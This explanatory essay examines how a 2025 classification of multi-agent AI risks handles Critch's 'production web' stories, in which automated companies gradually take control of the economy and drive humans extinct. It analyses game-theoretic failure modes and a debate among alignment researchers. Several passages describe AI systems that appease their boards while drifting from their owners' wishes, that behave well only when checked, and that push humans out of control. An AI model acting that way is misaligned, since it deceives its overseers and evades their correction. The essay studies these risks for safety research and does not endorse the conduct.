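# How 2025 classifications of multi-agent AI risk handle the "production web" stories

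## What are the production web stories, and what did the 2025 report set out to classify?

The production web stories are short fictional scenarios in which automated companies trade more and more with one another until people lose control of the economy and eventually die out. Andrew Critch published them on 31 March 2021 in the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "production web" is a network of automated companies that can run without outside input. In every version, AI technology leads to extinction, but no single company, person or AI system is the cause. Writers on the future of AI call such scenarios "multipolar" because they involve several powerful parties, whereas "unipolar" scenarios have only one.

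In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and carries out research on cooperation involving AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues), a long classification of the ways groups of AI agents can cause harm. An AI agent here is a system that pursues goals with some independence instead of only answering requests. The report's subject looks close to Critch's, but the report never uses the phrase "production web" and does not cite the 2021 essay. Anyone who places the stories in its categories therefore has to interpret its definitions and check each one against the plot.

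### The first story: managers go first

Version 1a begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relations, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate most of their own jobs by letting the software direct their staff and handle some quarrels.

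The tools spread through nearly every industry and take over management jobs at various levels, sometimes the chief executive's. Companies that hold back start to fall behind their rivals, so they automate whether or not anyone there likes the idea. Critch calls this competitive pressure, and most of the later plot depends on it.

Companies close to full automation finish work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. They gradually form their own small economy, spread across materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of "precision manufacturing" company joins them, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these sectors supply what a factory needs to build the next one, so the web no longer needs outside suppliers. One member company then develops an "engineer assistant" that can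 write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies in the web, and those workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its own sector, but says their true objectives are large and opaque networks of parameters, the numbers inside a trained AI system. Developers tuned these parameters to yield productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. "Maximising production" is therefore an outsider's summary of the companies' behaviour, and no one can simply look up their true objectives.

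At first people benefit, because the web sells them plentiful goods and services at very low prices. Meanwhile its deals become too fast for human-run banks, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but the companies no longer leave a trail of payments in human currencies, and audits reveal very little.

The board members of the fully mechanised companies are worried and overwhelmed. They cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", because both look the same to them as long as cheap goods keep arriving. A company that serves people would keep supplying them even if it had nothing to gain, whereas one that appeases them would supply them only while it needed them to stay out of the way.

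In the story, antitrust policy doesn't help opponents of the web either. It relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by its effect on consumers, and consumers are getting more for less. The opponents therefore find it difficult or impossible to show harm.

People eventually become certain that the companies have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, strongly defended and essential to daily life, so nobody can stop them. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water, oxygen and other resources that humans need but machines don't gradually dwindle until humans can no longer survive, without any attack or moment of takeover.

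### What the other versions change

Version 1b swaps the order in which jobs disappear. The new algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, so engineers automate their own jobs first, in some companies all the way up to the chief technology officer's. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, and some use the coding tool to build automated negotiators. Management jobs go later, when a company in the web develops a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. From there, the story is the same as in 1a.

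In version 1c, companies again automate management first, but banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate heavily to keep up with the flow of transactions, so the web can use them and has no need to leave the financial system. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies and their banks spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and those countries' output, exports and supply of goods boom. Countries with stricter rules either relax them too or become less important. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down and return to a more human-centred economy, but governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The web is not shut down, and the story ends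 the same way as 1a.

Of the three versions, 1c is the best reply to a sceptical reader. In it, governments can demand reports from the companies but still lose, because they are competing with each other for those companies. A reader of 1a may well think that the problem was the untraceable money and that decent reporting rules would have solved it.

The rest is the same in all three stories. Automation rises, human control shrinks, and humans go extinct. Critch says explicitly that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind in tracking the companies, as long as they do at some point.

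A fourth version, 1d, tells the same story on a faster timeline. A fictional company launches a digital currency called GasCoin and gives away bargaining software. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that do business by themselves under coded contracts. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. They hand out free houses, partly to keep homeowners from pressing for regulation. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and humans lose the same resources as in the earlier versions.

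Critch offers the stories as illustrations and suggests that readers who find them easy to imagine probably do so because the background market forces seem realistic. In a review that appears with the essay, one reader ranked it among the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios but objected that nearly all the stories assume a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and always does. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The objection applies to the early step where laggards fall behind, since a company with plenty of slack can refuse the software for years. The same reader expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors, and version 1c suggests what that work might look like.

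### Processes that survive a change of cast

Critch wrote several versions of the production web story to introduce the general idea of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps and resumes when an agent is diverted.

An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep walking and the stray tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who fills which role. Whoever is in front pays more attention to the route and the people behind mostly follow, but the person in front can change several times and the group still arrives. Critch adds that if you want to keep one particular person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk only that person out of it.

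Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained the term "agent-agnostic" in a comment under the name tkgilbert. A process is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than the identities of particular agents do. To understand such a failure, one would ask about the market's structure, including whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in, and whether unions exist, because the conduct of individual firms would not be a sufficient explanation.

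In the production web stories, the RAAP is the competitive pressure to produce, which Critch also describes as a control loop. In the essay's second, non-commercial example, two countries monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. Machines retaliate automatically in one variant, and human officers retaliate under public instructions in the other. In both, a detection system malfunctions and everyone dies. The RAAP in both variants is the deterrence of major threats with major threats.

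Critch gives two accounts of how a production web could cause human extinction, and each suggests a different remedy. In the first, many agents together destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none bearing primary responsibility. The remedy would be to give every agent strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. In the second, pressure to produce more gives rise to processes that first take control away from humans and then drive them extinct. The remedy would be to lower that pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considers the accounts compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, and thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. Critch also suspects that some of these processes would continue even if people corrected or closed individual companies and AI systems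 one by one.

The three slow versions work a little like a controlled comparison in which the agents vary and the outcome stays the same. They make the claim precise enough to argue about: if the pressure persists, the outcome will be the same regardless of who automates first or whether the banks keep up. Critch wrote all the endings, so the stories are not evidence that real economies behave this way.

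### Who wrote the 2025 report, and why

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, led a team of forty-four authors from universities including Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto, companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several nonprofits. Different people led different sections. Jan Kulveit of Charles University, for instance, led the one on emergent agency, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan led the one on information asymmetries. Hammond and colleagues state that, with so many authors, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. It is therefore safer to treat the report as a collection of expert sections under one scheme than as a statement of shared views.

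The work began in 2023 with discussions between the foundation and members of what is now the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of the case studies came from a hackathon that the foundation ran with Apart Research the same year. By December 2023 the scheme was mostly in its final form, and Hammond (2023) presented it to other researchers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a short talk with the same title as the later report.

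Developers test AI systems one at a time, although deployed systems will increasingly meet and adapt to each other. In *New Report*, its announcement of 19 February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that most research and policy discussion concerns single agents or less advanced AI, and that groups of agents pose distinct risks. It also concedes that most of these dynamics have not yet emerged. The report itself therefore tries to name those risks, and to describe specific mechanisms behind them, before they become common.

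### Three terms from game theory

Much of the scheme comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The scheme relies mainly on three terms from that field.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If you hire an estate agent to sell your flat, you are the principal. In the 2025 report the agents are AI systems, and a principal can be an individual, a group or some other body.

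In a mixed-motive setting, agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. For example, two flatmates who share a kitchen both want it clean, but each would rather the other did the scrubbing. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive, and they expect AI agents that faithfully serve different people to inherit the same mix of shared and conflicting interests.

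The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose two people both want the last orange, one for its juice and the other for the peel, to flavour a cake. If they cut it in half, each gets half of what they wanted and throws away something the other could have used. Both do better if one takes all the juice and the other all the peel, so that arrangement is on the frontier and the even split is not. If $u_i(x)$ measures how well outcome $x$ meets agent $i$'s objective, then $x$ is on the frontier when no available outcome $y$ has $u_i(y) \geq u_i(x)$ for every agent and $u_j(y) > u_j(x)$ for at least one.

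This test is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't measure fairness and counts only the agents on the list. If both people had wanted only the juice, giving one of them the whole orange would also be on the frontier, because any juice for the other would come out of that person's share. An outcome can be on the frontier for two traders and terrible for their neighbours, so the choice of whom to include can determine the answer before anyone looks at the outcome.

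### Two questions, three failure modes

In the 2025 report, a failure mode is one of three kinds of bad outcome, distinguished by two questions. In the 2023 talk, Hammond first asked whether cooperation among the agents is desirable. If it is, the second question is what sort of game they are playing, which depends on how far their objectives overlap.

| Do we want the agents to cooperate? | How do their objectives relate? | Failure mode |
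|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical, or nearly so | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Different but overlapping | Conflict |
| Yes | Completely opposed | None: one agent can gain only if another loses |
| No | Does not decide the category | Collusion |

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The rules differ on which way to pull over for an ambulance. Each model had learned a good rule, but together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training did so in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect this category to shrink as AI becomes more capable, since agents that share a goal and can communicate can usually agree on a plan.

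The report uses "conflict" in what it acknowledges is an unusually wide sense, to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also the exhaustion of a shared natural resource and a race to the bottom on legislation, which can happen without violence or even a quarrel. The flatmates are in conflict once the kitchen is filthy and both would have preferred to take turns. As an example of conflict in a more familiar sense, the report cites an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations. All five language models they tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

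Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically at a third party's expense. The standard example is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. More capable agents may make both collusion and conflict worse, because in both the agents' objectives differ from what people want, and greater skill helps the agents pursue those objectives.

The first sorting question contains a "we" that the report never fully defines. The report refers to the system's "intended behaviour", but this leaves open whose intention counts. In the price-fixing case, the firms are happy with their cooperation and the customers are not, so "we" evidently includes something like the public as well as the agents and their principals. The ambiguity hardly matters in simple cases, but it matters a good deal where owners, customers and everyone else want different things, or where what they want changes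 over time.

The three modes also do not cover every harm. Some harms come from agents that are incompetent or easy to attack, whatever their objectives, and the report discusses these among the risk factors.

### Seven risk factors

A risk factor is a mechanism by which a failure mode can come about. Hammond and colleagues list seven:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
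- Network effects: a small change in the members of a network, or in who connects to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole.
- Selection pressures: training, and later choices about which agents to keep or replace, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops and become hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss mutual gains, and agents that can may also make believable threats.
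- Emergent agency: a group of agents can have goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: interacting agents open up attacks and weaknesses that a single system does not have.

None of these risk factors is unique to AI, and most are largely independent of what the agents want. Hidden information can cause a team with a single goal to fail, just as it can cause conflict between rivals. The authors stress that the seven categories are "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". They give the example of a conflict that starts because one side knows something the other does not, escalates because each side reacts to the other's moves, and continues because neither can make a promise the other believes. All three risk factors apply to that conflict, so it would be a mistake to choose one as the right label.

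The boundaries between the factors also changed before the report was published. In a December 2023 talk, Hammond listed an eighth factor, problems with training data, which the published report treats partly under selection pressures. He also listed "emergent behavior", which became the narrower "emergent agency" in the report.

The scheme lets a reader describe how something went wrong without first deciding which of the three failure modes applies, that is, whether the agents miscoordinated, fought or colluded. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, for example, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. In their overview of case studies, Hammond and colleagues list the crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any failure mode.

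## Does the report mention the stories, and do they fall within its scope?

Hammond and colleagues don't name the production web, but they cite two works that Critch co-wrote, one older than the 2021 essay and one newer, and each contains a version of the story. It is harder to tell whether the story falls within their scope, because they exclude the problem of single AI systems that don't do what their owners want, and several readers of the essay thought the story was really about that problem.

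### An economy without people, 2020

The older work, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* by Critch and Krueger (2020), is a research agenda on preventing human extinction. It treats the use of AI as delegation and counts the parties on each side. In single/single delegation, one person or one well-organised institution hands a task to one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions hand tasks to many systems. Most research on catastrophic AI risk had studied single/single delegation, but Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in that arrangement for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, the creators might disagree about how to use the system or decide to sell copies, and rival groups would build their own.

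Critch and Krueger leave open whether the world needs new technical methods before that happens. An optimist could point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. But the Flash Crash could support a pessimist's view, as could the First World War, when military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. Critch and Krueger think it wise to prepare, and present this as a value judgement rather than a prediction.

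The agenda later describes an economy that no longer needs people. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations in finance, supply chains or manufacturing, hoping to make those industries more transparent or efficient. Eventually such corporations might also run mines, oil wells and forests, and supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have no bargaining power left.

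Critch and Krueger call such an economy "prepotent", meaning that it changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop it, even if they all agreed to. It could cause extinction because humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already operate on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill us unless someone took care to prevent it. Nobody is responsible for this in the scenario, because no single team built the economy, though the corporations could still coordinate to provide something like welfare and environmental protection.

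The fragility argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the Earth under prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. A machine economy that grew out of the human one would start with breathable air and full rivers. Critch and Krueger partly answer this objection by arguing that changes nobody can stop may compound until one of the many conditions for human life fails.

Much of the production web is already in this scenario, including the closed loop of industries, the loss of bargaining power and the deadly side effects. The agenda also uses the word "agent-agnostic", but to describe AI systems, which may be tools, agents or whole societies of machines, rather than processes as in 2021. It lacks a detailed plot. On 19 November 2020, Critch published another essay, about which areas of AI research matter for human survival. According to the opening note of *What Multipolar Failure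 Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that essay stressed the value of thinking about many agents and many stakeholders but gave no concrete extinction scenarios, which the 2021 stories then provided.

### The 2023 version and its place under "diffusion of responsibility"

Critch returned to the story in June 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is accountable. The method comes from safety engineers, who start from an accident and divide its possible causes with a series of questions until every case fits a category.

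| Question | Answer | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| If so, did its creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| If so, did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| If so, did they intend harm? | No | 4. Wilful indifference |
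| If so, did they act mainly for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation |

"Story 1b: The Production Web" belongs to Type 1, together with the Flash Crash and a story about employers who use an algorithm to reject applicants likely to be arrested. It qualifies on the first question alone, because many firms built and adopted the management software and no one group is accountable for the result. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types, which all concern the creators' intentions, miss something.

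The 2023 label means that there is no single culprit, but it doesn't specify what the companies were pursuing or whether anyone wanted them to cooperate. The 2025 report's failure modes depend on those two things, so the 2023 label isn't enough to classify the stories under them.

Critch and Russell also changed the story. Each company now pursues roughly a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, instead of maximising production. The software learned this mixture by imitating human business leaders. They dropped the digital currencies and the antitrust problem. The ending is also less final, because people still have to decide when and how to physically shut the web down. At best they manage it but face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, and at worst they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

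Critch and Russell distinguish two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally because it makes them faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. The second pressure reinforces the first by drawing trade away from any firm that still waits for human approval.

Auditing one company at a time won't reveal a pattern that exists only between companies, so Critch and Russell want institutions that can observe how computing systems interact worldwide. Those institutions would also assess whether people can still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy".

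The 2023 paper's reference list includes neither the 2020 agenda nor the 2021 essay, so a reader who first encounters the production web in that paper can't tell from the references that Critch had told the story before.

### What the 2025 report cites

Hammond and colleagues cite the 2020 agenda in three places. One is the introduction, where it is among five works cited for the claim that aligning AI agents with different actors won't prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. Another is under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", where it is also one of five works, cited for the claim that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". This second claim is stronger than anything Critch and Krueger conclude about single/single delegation, because they leave open whether it is enough.

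The third citation is in the review of related work, which also cites the 2023 paper. Hammond and colleagues credit the two works with "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes" but set them aside because they want "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". They don't specify which vignettes they mean. Critch and Russell tell seven stories, including one about a leaked collection of artificial hate speech and one about an email assistant that makes its users distrust each other. The production web is probably among the vignettes Hammond and colleagues had in mind, because it is the only one of the seven in which humanity may die out. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2023 paper once more, as one of three sources for the possibility of an eventual "loss of control".

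Hammond and colleagues cite several posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, including Eric Drexler's on how to use very capable AI systems without letting them collude. Critch's 2021 essay also appeared there, so a dislike of informal sources doesn't explain its absence from the report.

The stories' documented influence on the report is therefore limited to five citations. These show that two works containing versions of the story helped support a general point about alignment, and that Hammond and colleagues decided against using such stories as examples. Nothing in the citations establishes that the production web shaped any of the three failure modes or seven risk factors.

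Other links are weaker. Critch, Krueger and Russell are not among the report's authors, and none of them is named in its acknowledgements. Three of the report's authors, Vincent Conitzer, Michael Dennis and Caspar Oesterheld, had written other papers with Critch. They may well have known the stories, but working with Critch on another subject is weak evidence that the stories influenced the report.

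Some close resemblances are only weak evidence that the report drew on the earlier work. The Flash Crash appears in the 2020 agenda, the 2023 paper and the 2025 report, but it is the obvious example for anyone writing about interacting algorithms. The report's case study on automated deterrence resembles Critch's story of two countries whose weapons retaliate automatically, but people have worried about such systems since the Cold War. The report's paragraph on "accountability diffusion" is close in name and content to Type 1 of the 2023 paper, but Hammond and colleagues cite other works there.

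### The rules on scope

A report can cover a kind of risk without mentioning a particular story about it. Hammond and colleagues list six rules for what they include: specific mechanisms, several agents, advanced AI, real-world examples, a technical perspective and concrete directions for research. The production web easily meets the requirement of advanced AI, and its competitive pressure could count as a specific mechanism. Three of the other rules need more care to apply.

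Hammond and colleagues ground their risks "wherever possible" in real events, earlier research or new experiments rather than speculation. Under this rule, a story about the future can't serve as a case study. But the rule concerns how risks are illustrated, and an invented story may still depict a risk that belongs in the classification. They also acknowledge that some dynamics they include, such as emergent agency, remain hard to test with current systems, even in toy settings.

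The technical perspective excludes more of the plot. A classification built around AI systems and their interactions won't cover much of the competition between governments in version 1c or the failure of antitrust law in version 1a. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to their expertise and the need to keep the report manageable.

The rule about several agents could exclude the story. A risk is out of scope if it could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system, and a footnote applies this to the problem of alignment. Hammond and colleagues define alignment as an AI system acting according to the values and preferences of its principal. They call this the "thin" sense, in contrast to a "thick" sense in which the system's behaviour must also be good or beneficial. An AI that faithfully helps a company poison a river is aligned in the thin sense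 only. The exclusion therefore covers systems that fail their own principals, but not harm from systems that serve their principals well.

### The objection that each company is misaligned

In the comments under the 2021 essay, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that the AI systems in the stories fail in the familiar way, because they are not aligned with the goals of their own users and owners. Kosoy accepted that having many agents could create extra problems. For example, AI systems that are aligned with different users might still ruin a shared resource, or an aligned system might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But Kosoy didn't think the stories were about either problem.

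Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed and went through the plot. Critch's description of the companies' opaque, trained objectives sounded to him like a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. A company aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, but its resources would end up serving those shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. Its AI chief executive would discuss the situation openly with the worried board.

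The 2023 version doesn't resolve this. Software that imitates executives and learns their desire for size and status may be more plausible than software that aims to maximise production, but it still isn't serving the shareholders.

Critch asked Kosoy to identify a particular decision in the stories that showed a badly misaligned system, instead of inferring misalignment from the ending. The request was reasonable, and Christiano conceded that the stories describe few concrete decisions. This lack of detail is a weakness in the stories, because it also makes it hard to show that the companies were well aligned.

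### A matter of degree

Critch's main reply was that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas it is a matter of degree. Researchers will make systems more aligned without ever making them perfectly aligned, and Critch thinks it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1. One raised to the power of a million is still 1, but with 0.9999 the result is very different:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} = e^{1{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 0.9999} \approx e^{-100.005} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

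That is about 4 in $10^{44}$, which is effectively zero. The example works as a warning against rounding, but it needs several assumptions to serve as a model of the production web.

It assumes that losses accumulate, with each step keeping 99.99 per cent of what the previous step left. This could describe a chain of AI systems in which each designs its successor, but it wouldn't describe a million separate decisions that are each 99.99 per cent as good as the owner would like, because their average quality would still be 99.99 per cent.

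It also assumes that nobody repairs the damage along the way. Without repairs, half the alignment is gone after about 6,900 steps. If a board could fully restore alignment after every thousand steps, it would never fall below about 90 per cent. Critch acknowledged a version of this point in the same comment, saying that systems close enough to perfect alignment might converge on it by themselves, but doubted that this would work for a wide range of systems.

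One can also read 0.9999 as the chance that a single step goes right, so that the result is the chance that a million independent steps all go right. On average a hundred of them would go wrong, which is disastrous if one error is fatal but fairly good if most errors are small and reversible. The steps are probably not independent, because the companies in the story use variants of the same software. Their errors would tend to occur together, which makes both an error-free run and a simultaneous failure everywhere more likely.

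The exponent is the number of steps, not the number of companies, which matters for scope. One AI system that takes a million steps could drift as far as a thousand systems that take a thousand steps each. The arithmetic is a reason to worry about imperfect alignment, but it doesn't show that the problem requires more than one agent.

### Why the boards stop checking

The part of Critch's reply that requires several agents is about company boards. At first, each AI chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act more and more without meeting first, even if the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement, so Critch calls the outcome a bargaining failure.

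Christiano replied that such an AI is a textbook case of misalignment. If it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, and behaves well only when someone can check, then it has the defect that alignment research tries to remove. Another commenter suggested that the two might be imagining different kinds of meeting. The AI was only slightly misaligned if a small team can correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if the correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training it.

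Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented, extended the objection to governments, arguing that a handful of powerful states could force companies to slow down and that honest AI advisers would warn those states' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment of single systems would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans went extinct, and at most about 3 per cent on a takeover by a single power. Neither figure came from a model, so they reflect how strongly Critch held the view and are little evidence of whether it is right.

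One way to apply the scope rule is to imagine that a single conglomerate, run by one AI system, owns all the mines, power stations and factories in the web. It could still be self-sufficient, and if its AI were as misaligned as Christiano thinks, people could still lose their water and oxygen. On Christiano's reading, the risk therefore arises in much the same way with one system, and the story is mostly out of scope. On Critch's reading, the conglomerate would be much safer. It would have no rivals, so its board could keep holding the meetings. The preference for automated trading partners would also disappear, because there would be nobody else to trade with.

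The story is therefore in scope on Critch's reading, and part of it is in scope even on the objectors' reading. Shulman thought competition was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues define their subject more broadly elsewhere in the introduction, including risks that are "much more challenging" with several agents as well as those that arise only then. A company that falls behind its rivals whenever it pauses to check its AI has a harder alignment problem than a monopoly does. The report's scope includes that added difficulty, but not any flaw that a management assistant already had when its developer sold it.

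## Are the companies failing to coordinate, or are they in conflict?

In Critch's account of the company boards, each board wishes the others would slow down, but none does, and eventually everyone dies. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a story of conflict, although the companies trade peacefully throughout. Most people would call it a failure to coordinate, but Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" more narrowly. Classifying the story as conflict also depends on counting the boards' interests. If the software's objectives count instead, the companies may not be failing at anything.

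### Similar goals and identical goals

Miscoordination requires agents to have identical or nearly identical preferences over outcomes. Two sprinters competing for the same gold medal don't meet this condition, because each prefers a different winner. Two rowers in one boat meet it if they care only about whether the boat wins. Hammond and colleagues point out that even teammates rarely have strictly identical preferences, since each may want to score the winning point.

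The companies in the production web have conflicting goals. Critch describes each of them as roughly maximising production in its own sector, and a mining company with that aim would rather win a contract than lose it to a rival. Its interests overlap more with a power company's, because both gain from trading with each other, but they still disagree about the price of electricity.

There is a decent case for stretching the term "failure to coordinate" to cover the companies. Hammond and colleagues allow for goals that are only approximately identical, and give the example of two self-driving cars on the same road. Both would lose far more in a crash than either could gain by risky overtaking, so they have almost the same goal even if they belong to different people. Every board would likewise lose far more from extinction than it could gain from any contract.

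The two cases differ in how much a single decision matters. One car that overtakes badly can cause a crash by itself. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 companies can gain 1 by dropping its human checks, but doing so adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every company loses 500. The added danger raises the company's own expected loss by only $0.001 \times 500 = 0.5$, which is less than it gains. If all 1,000 drop their checks, the disaster is certain, and each company loses 500 in order to gain 1. The companies share a very large interest in avoiding this, but the setting is mixed-motive because each would still prefer that the others keep their checks while it drops its own.

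### Two matches with the definition of conflict

Conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. Two of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a race to the bottom on legislation and the depletion of a common natural resource, also occur in Critch's stories.

The race to the bottom is in version 1c, where countries compete for the automated companies. The wording fits, but the agents are governments, not AI systems. The answer also depends on the period considered, because countries that loosen their rules boom at first and their citizens get more goods. If all countries had kept their rules, they would have missed the boom but kept their people, so the outcome is clearly off the frontier only if one also counts the later losses.

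How closely the depleted resources resemble a commons depends on whose needs count as the companies' own. Users of a commons usually ruin something they need themselves, as when fishers run out of fish. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies use up resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines". The companies lose nothing by using up the oxygen if only the machines' needs count, but if the boards' needs count too, the ending is clearly conflict, because the directors need oxygen to survive.

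### One game with three sets of payoffs

A small game shows how much the classification depends on whose objectives count. The payoffs are invented, and the game doesn't come from Critch or from Hammond and colleagues. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop human checks on their software. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Choice | If the boards' interests count | If both want the same thing | If only the software's output counts |
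|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep checks | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A drops, B keeps | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| A keeps, B drops | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Both drop checks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Label if both drop | Conflict | Miscoordination | No failure between the agents |

The boards' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. If B keeps its checks, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. So both drop their checks and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both kept them. That outcome is off the frontier, and the case is classified as conflict.

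Oddly, under this definition one company can ruin another without being in "conflict" with it, while two companies that damage each other equally are in conflict. If A drops its checks and ruins B, a careful rival, A gets 4 and B gets 0. That outcome is on the frontier because B could do better only if A did worse.

Now suppose A and B want the same thing. They might be two divisions of one firm, whose systems can do business only if both wait for human approval or neither does. If both have dropped the checks, neither can gain by restoring them alone, although both would prefer to restore them together. This is miscoordination, and a single message ("let's both bring the checks back on Monday") would fix it. The same message would not work between the rival boards, because a board that expected its rival to restore the checks would gain even more by continuing without them.

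The 2023 version of the story includes a small coordination problem. Automated companies prefer automated partners because deals close faster, so a company whose partners have all dropped human approval has a reason to do the same. But the company also wants to take business from its competitors, and communicating with them wouldn't change that.

If only the software's output counts, both agents do best by dropping the checks, and each gets 5, the highest payoff in the table, even if people are dying. Counting the public as an agent wouldn't turn this into conflict, because the outcome stays on the Pareto frontier as long as any change would lower the software's payoff. Harm to third parties fits under collusion, if it fits anywhere in the scheme.

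Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and the game can accommodate that. Let $w$ be the weight that each company's software gives to output, with the remaining $1-w$ going to its board's interests. When both companies drop their checks, the software's payoff is

$$(1-w)\times 1 + w \times 5 = 1 + 4w,$$

and when both keep them it is 3. Dropping the checks is therefore worse for both agents when $w$ is below one half, which makes it conflict, and no failure at all when $w$ is above one half. But each agent does best by dropping its checks at every value of $w$. An observer who saw both companies abolish human approval couldn't tell from their conduct which label was right. The boards lose either way, since they get 1 instead of 3.

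It is unclear from the scheme whose objectives to use. Hammond and colleagues say that people usually want AI agents to achieve "their respective goals or the goals of those who deployed them". These goals are the same if every agent serves its principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues exclude ordinary alignment failures, so the reading that best suits their report is that the software roughly serves the boards, which makes the production web a case of conflict. On Christiano's reading, the software pursues its own ends, the companies get what they are after, and the failure is between each company and its owners.

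### Why the boards don't strike a deal

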